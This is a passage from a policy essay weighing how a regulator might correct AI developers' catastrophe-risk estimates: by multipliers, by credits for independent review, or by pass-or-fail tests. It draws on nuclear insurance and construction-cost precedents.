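The best argument for reductions is probably that they would encourage disclosure. If the correction stayed at ×20 permanently, a developer would have little to gain by letting outsiders re-estimate its risks. They might confirm its figure, which would leave the correction unchanged, or find a higher one. If confirmation cut the correction to ×10, a developer confident in its work would want the review, and its competitors would have to explain why they hadn't asked for one. The regulator would learn something about each company whether or not it asked for a review.

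Rules that ignore how careful a company is can also miss a chance to encourage care. Trout gives the example of the indemnity fees that the US government charged nuclear plants. It set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed number, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that private nuclear insurers, by contrast, have long used engineers' safety reports to vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent. It recommends that insurers of AI systems offer discounts on a similar scale for better safeguards.

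That precedent supports a fairly modest reduction. Taking 40 per cent off a ×20 correction leaves ×12, which would still put the example over the limit. The nuclear insurers also based their discounts on decades of engineering experience. A cut from ×20 to ×5 would be a 75 per cent reduction, with much less evidence to support it.

The first objection is that the number 20 is not based on past outcomes. HM Treasury had data from finished projects when it chose 66 per cent, even if there were only 13 of them. An AI regulator has no completed set of catastrophe estimates and outcomes, so it would have to invent the correction, the credits and the floor. The result would still look like a measurement, and a board might well feel reassured by a corrected risk of 1 in 10,600, although a different choice of scale would have made it 1 in 6,600.

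In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found it challenging to quantify how much confidence an argument about cyber misuse deserved, but they also found that trying to do so could improve the safety case. Their findings are a reason to ask developers for numbers, but a much weaker reason to use those numbers to decide whether a model goes on sale.

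Developers would also adapt their estimates to the correction. A company that privately believed its risk was 1 in 5,000, and knew that the regulator would multiply its estimate by 20, could report 1 in 100,000 so that the corrected figure matched its real belief. If it then earned a reduction in the multiplier to 10, the corrected figure would be 1 in 10,000, half the risk it believed it posed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) identifies a similar obstacle to taxing AI risk, showing that a tax can't produce the best outcome when developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe those beliefs.

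A credit for a re-estimate or a forecasting record is less likely to turn into paperwork than a credit for a risk plan, but it still could. Developers would learn which consultants tended to agree with them and which forecasts were easy to get right. The promoters of the Edinburgh tram had a full set of reviews and scores, but their allowance was still far too small.

Too large a correction would also do harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes how a regulator or insurer that dramatically overestimates a catastrophe's probability or severity could delay useful technology. If developers' estimates were only twice too low, the model in the example would have a risk of 1 in 50,000, and a ×20 correction would block it unnecessarily. Reductions would give a wrongly blocked developer a way to get the block lifted, which is a better argument for them than the need to reward safeguards.

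Independent verification could deal with much of the paperwork problem, but it can't supply the missing record of outcomes, so the objection about invented numbers seems more serious.

### Simpler rules

The regulator could apply the same fixed correction of ×20 to every developer's estimate. Developers would have nothing to negotiate, and real safety improvements would still lower the corrected figure by lowering the original estimate. But a fixed correction would treat careful and careless estimators alike, and developers would still be tempted to report a lower estimate. The regulator could reduce the correction for everyone if test forecasts across the industry turned out to be accurate, which is roughly how Flyvbjerg wanted construction uplifts to fall.

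The allowance could also be based on the developer's own uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a developer could compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. In the example, a developer with an average of 1 in 100,000 and an upper end of 1 in 5,000 would pass the first test and fail the second. Better evidence would narrow the interval, so the allowance would shrink without anyone awarding a credit. But the developer would choose the interval, and the Edinburgh tram's P90 shows that such intervals can be too narrow.

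Pass-or-fail requirements avoid the estimate altogether. *Declare and Justify* (2024) would require developers to list and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, and to halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable dangers or the assumptions didn't hold up. Anthropic has proposed a partly similar law. Quartz (2026) reported that it would require large developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the findings, and that the government could block or delay a dangerous release. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a two-stage decision. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

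These rules rely on observable results, such as whether experts found a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. A developer could still prepare for the particular test, and one that passed by luck would get the same result as one with far stronger safeguards. A pass also doesn't measure the remaining risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and not a measure of it, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and for what.

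Regulators can combine approaches. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends something similar for AI. Companies would mainly use capability limits to decide when they need more safeguards. Risk estimates would help set those limits but would not be the sole basis for any decision.

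A correction could play a minor role in that arrangement. A model would first have to pass the fixed tests. If its corrected risk was still over the limit, the regulator could order a further outside review or a restricted release instead of an automatic ban. The choice between ×10.5 and ×4.5 would then determine how closely reviewers examined the model, so an error in an invented number would do less damage.
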